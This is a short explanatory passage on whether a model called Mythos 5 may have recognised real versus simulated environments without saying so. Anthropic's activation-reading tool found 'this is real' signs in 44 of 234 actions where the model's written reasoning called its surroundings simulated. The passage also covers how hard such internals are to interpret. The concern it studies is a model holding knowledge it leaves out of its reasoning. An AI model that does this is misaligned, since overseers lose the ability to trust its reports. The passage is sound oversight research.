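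Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It used a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences, and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. That could mean the model had information it didn't write down, but the tool's output sometimes contains made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It places more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

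Access to a model's internals can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but the rest moves to the interpretation of those internals. Internals can rule out explanations that behaviour in a test can't, because a model that has detected that its target is real should differ internally from one that hasn't, even when the two act alike. To use that difference, the observer has to know what a pattern of activations means, and researchers usually establish this by matching activations to situations or behaviour they already understand. The old data may not show whether the match still holds after a shift to a situation the model has never encountered.
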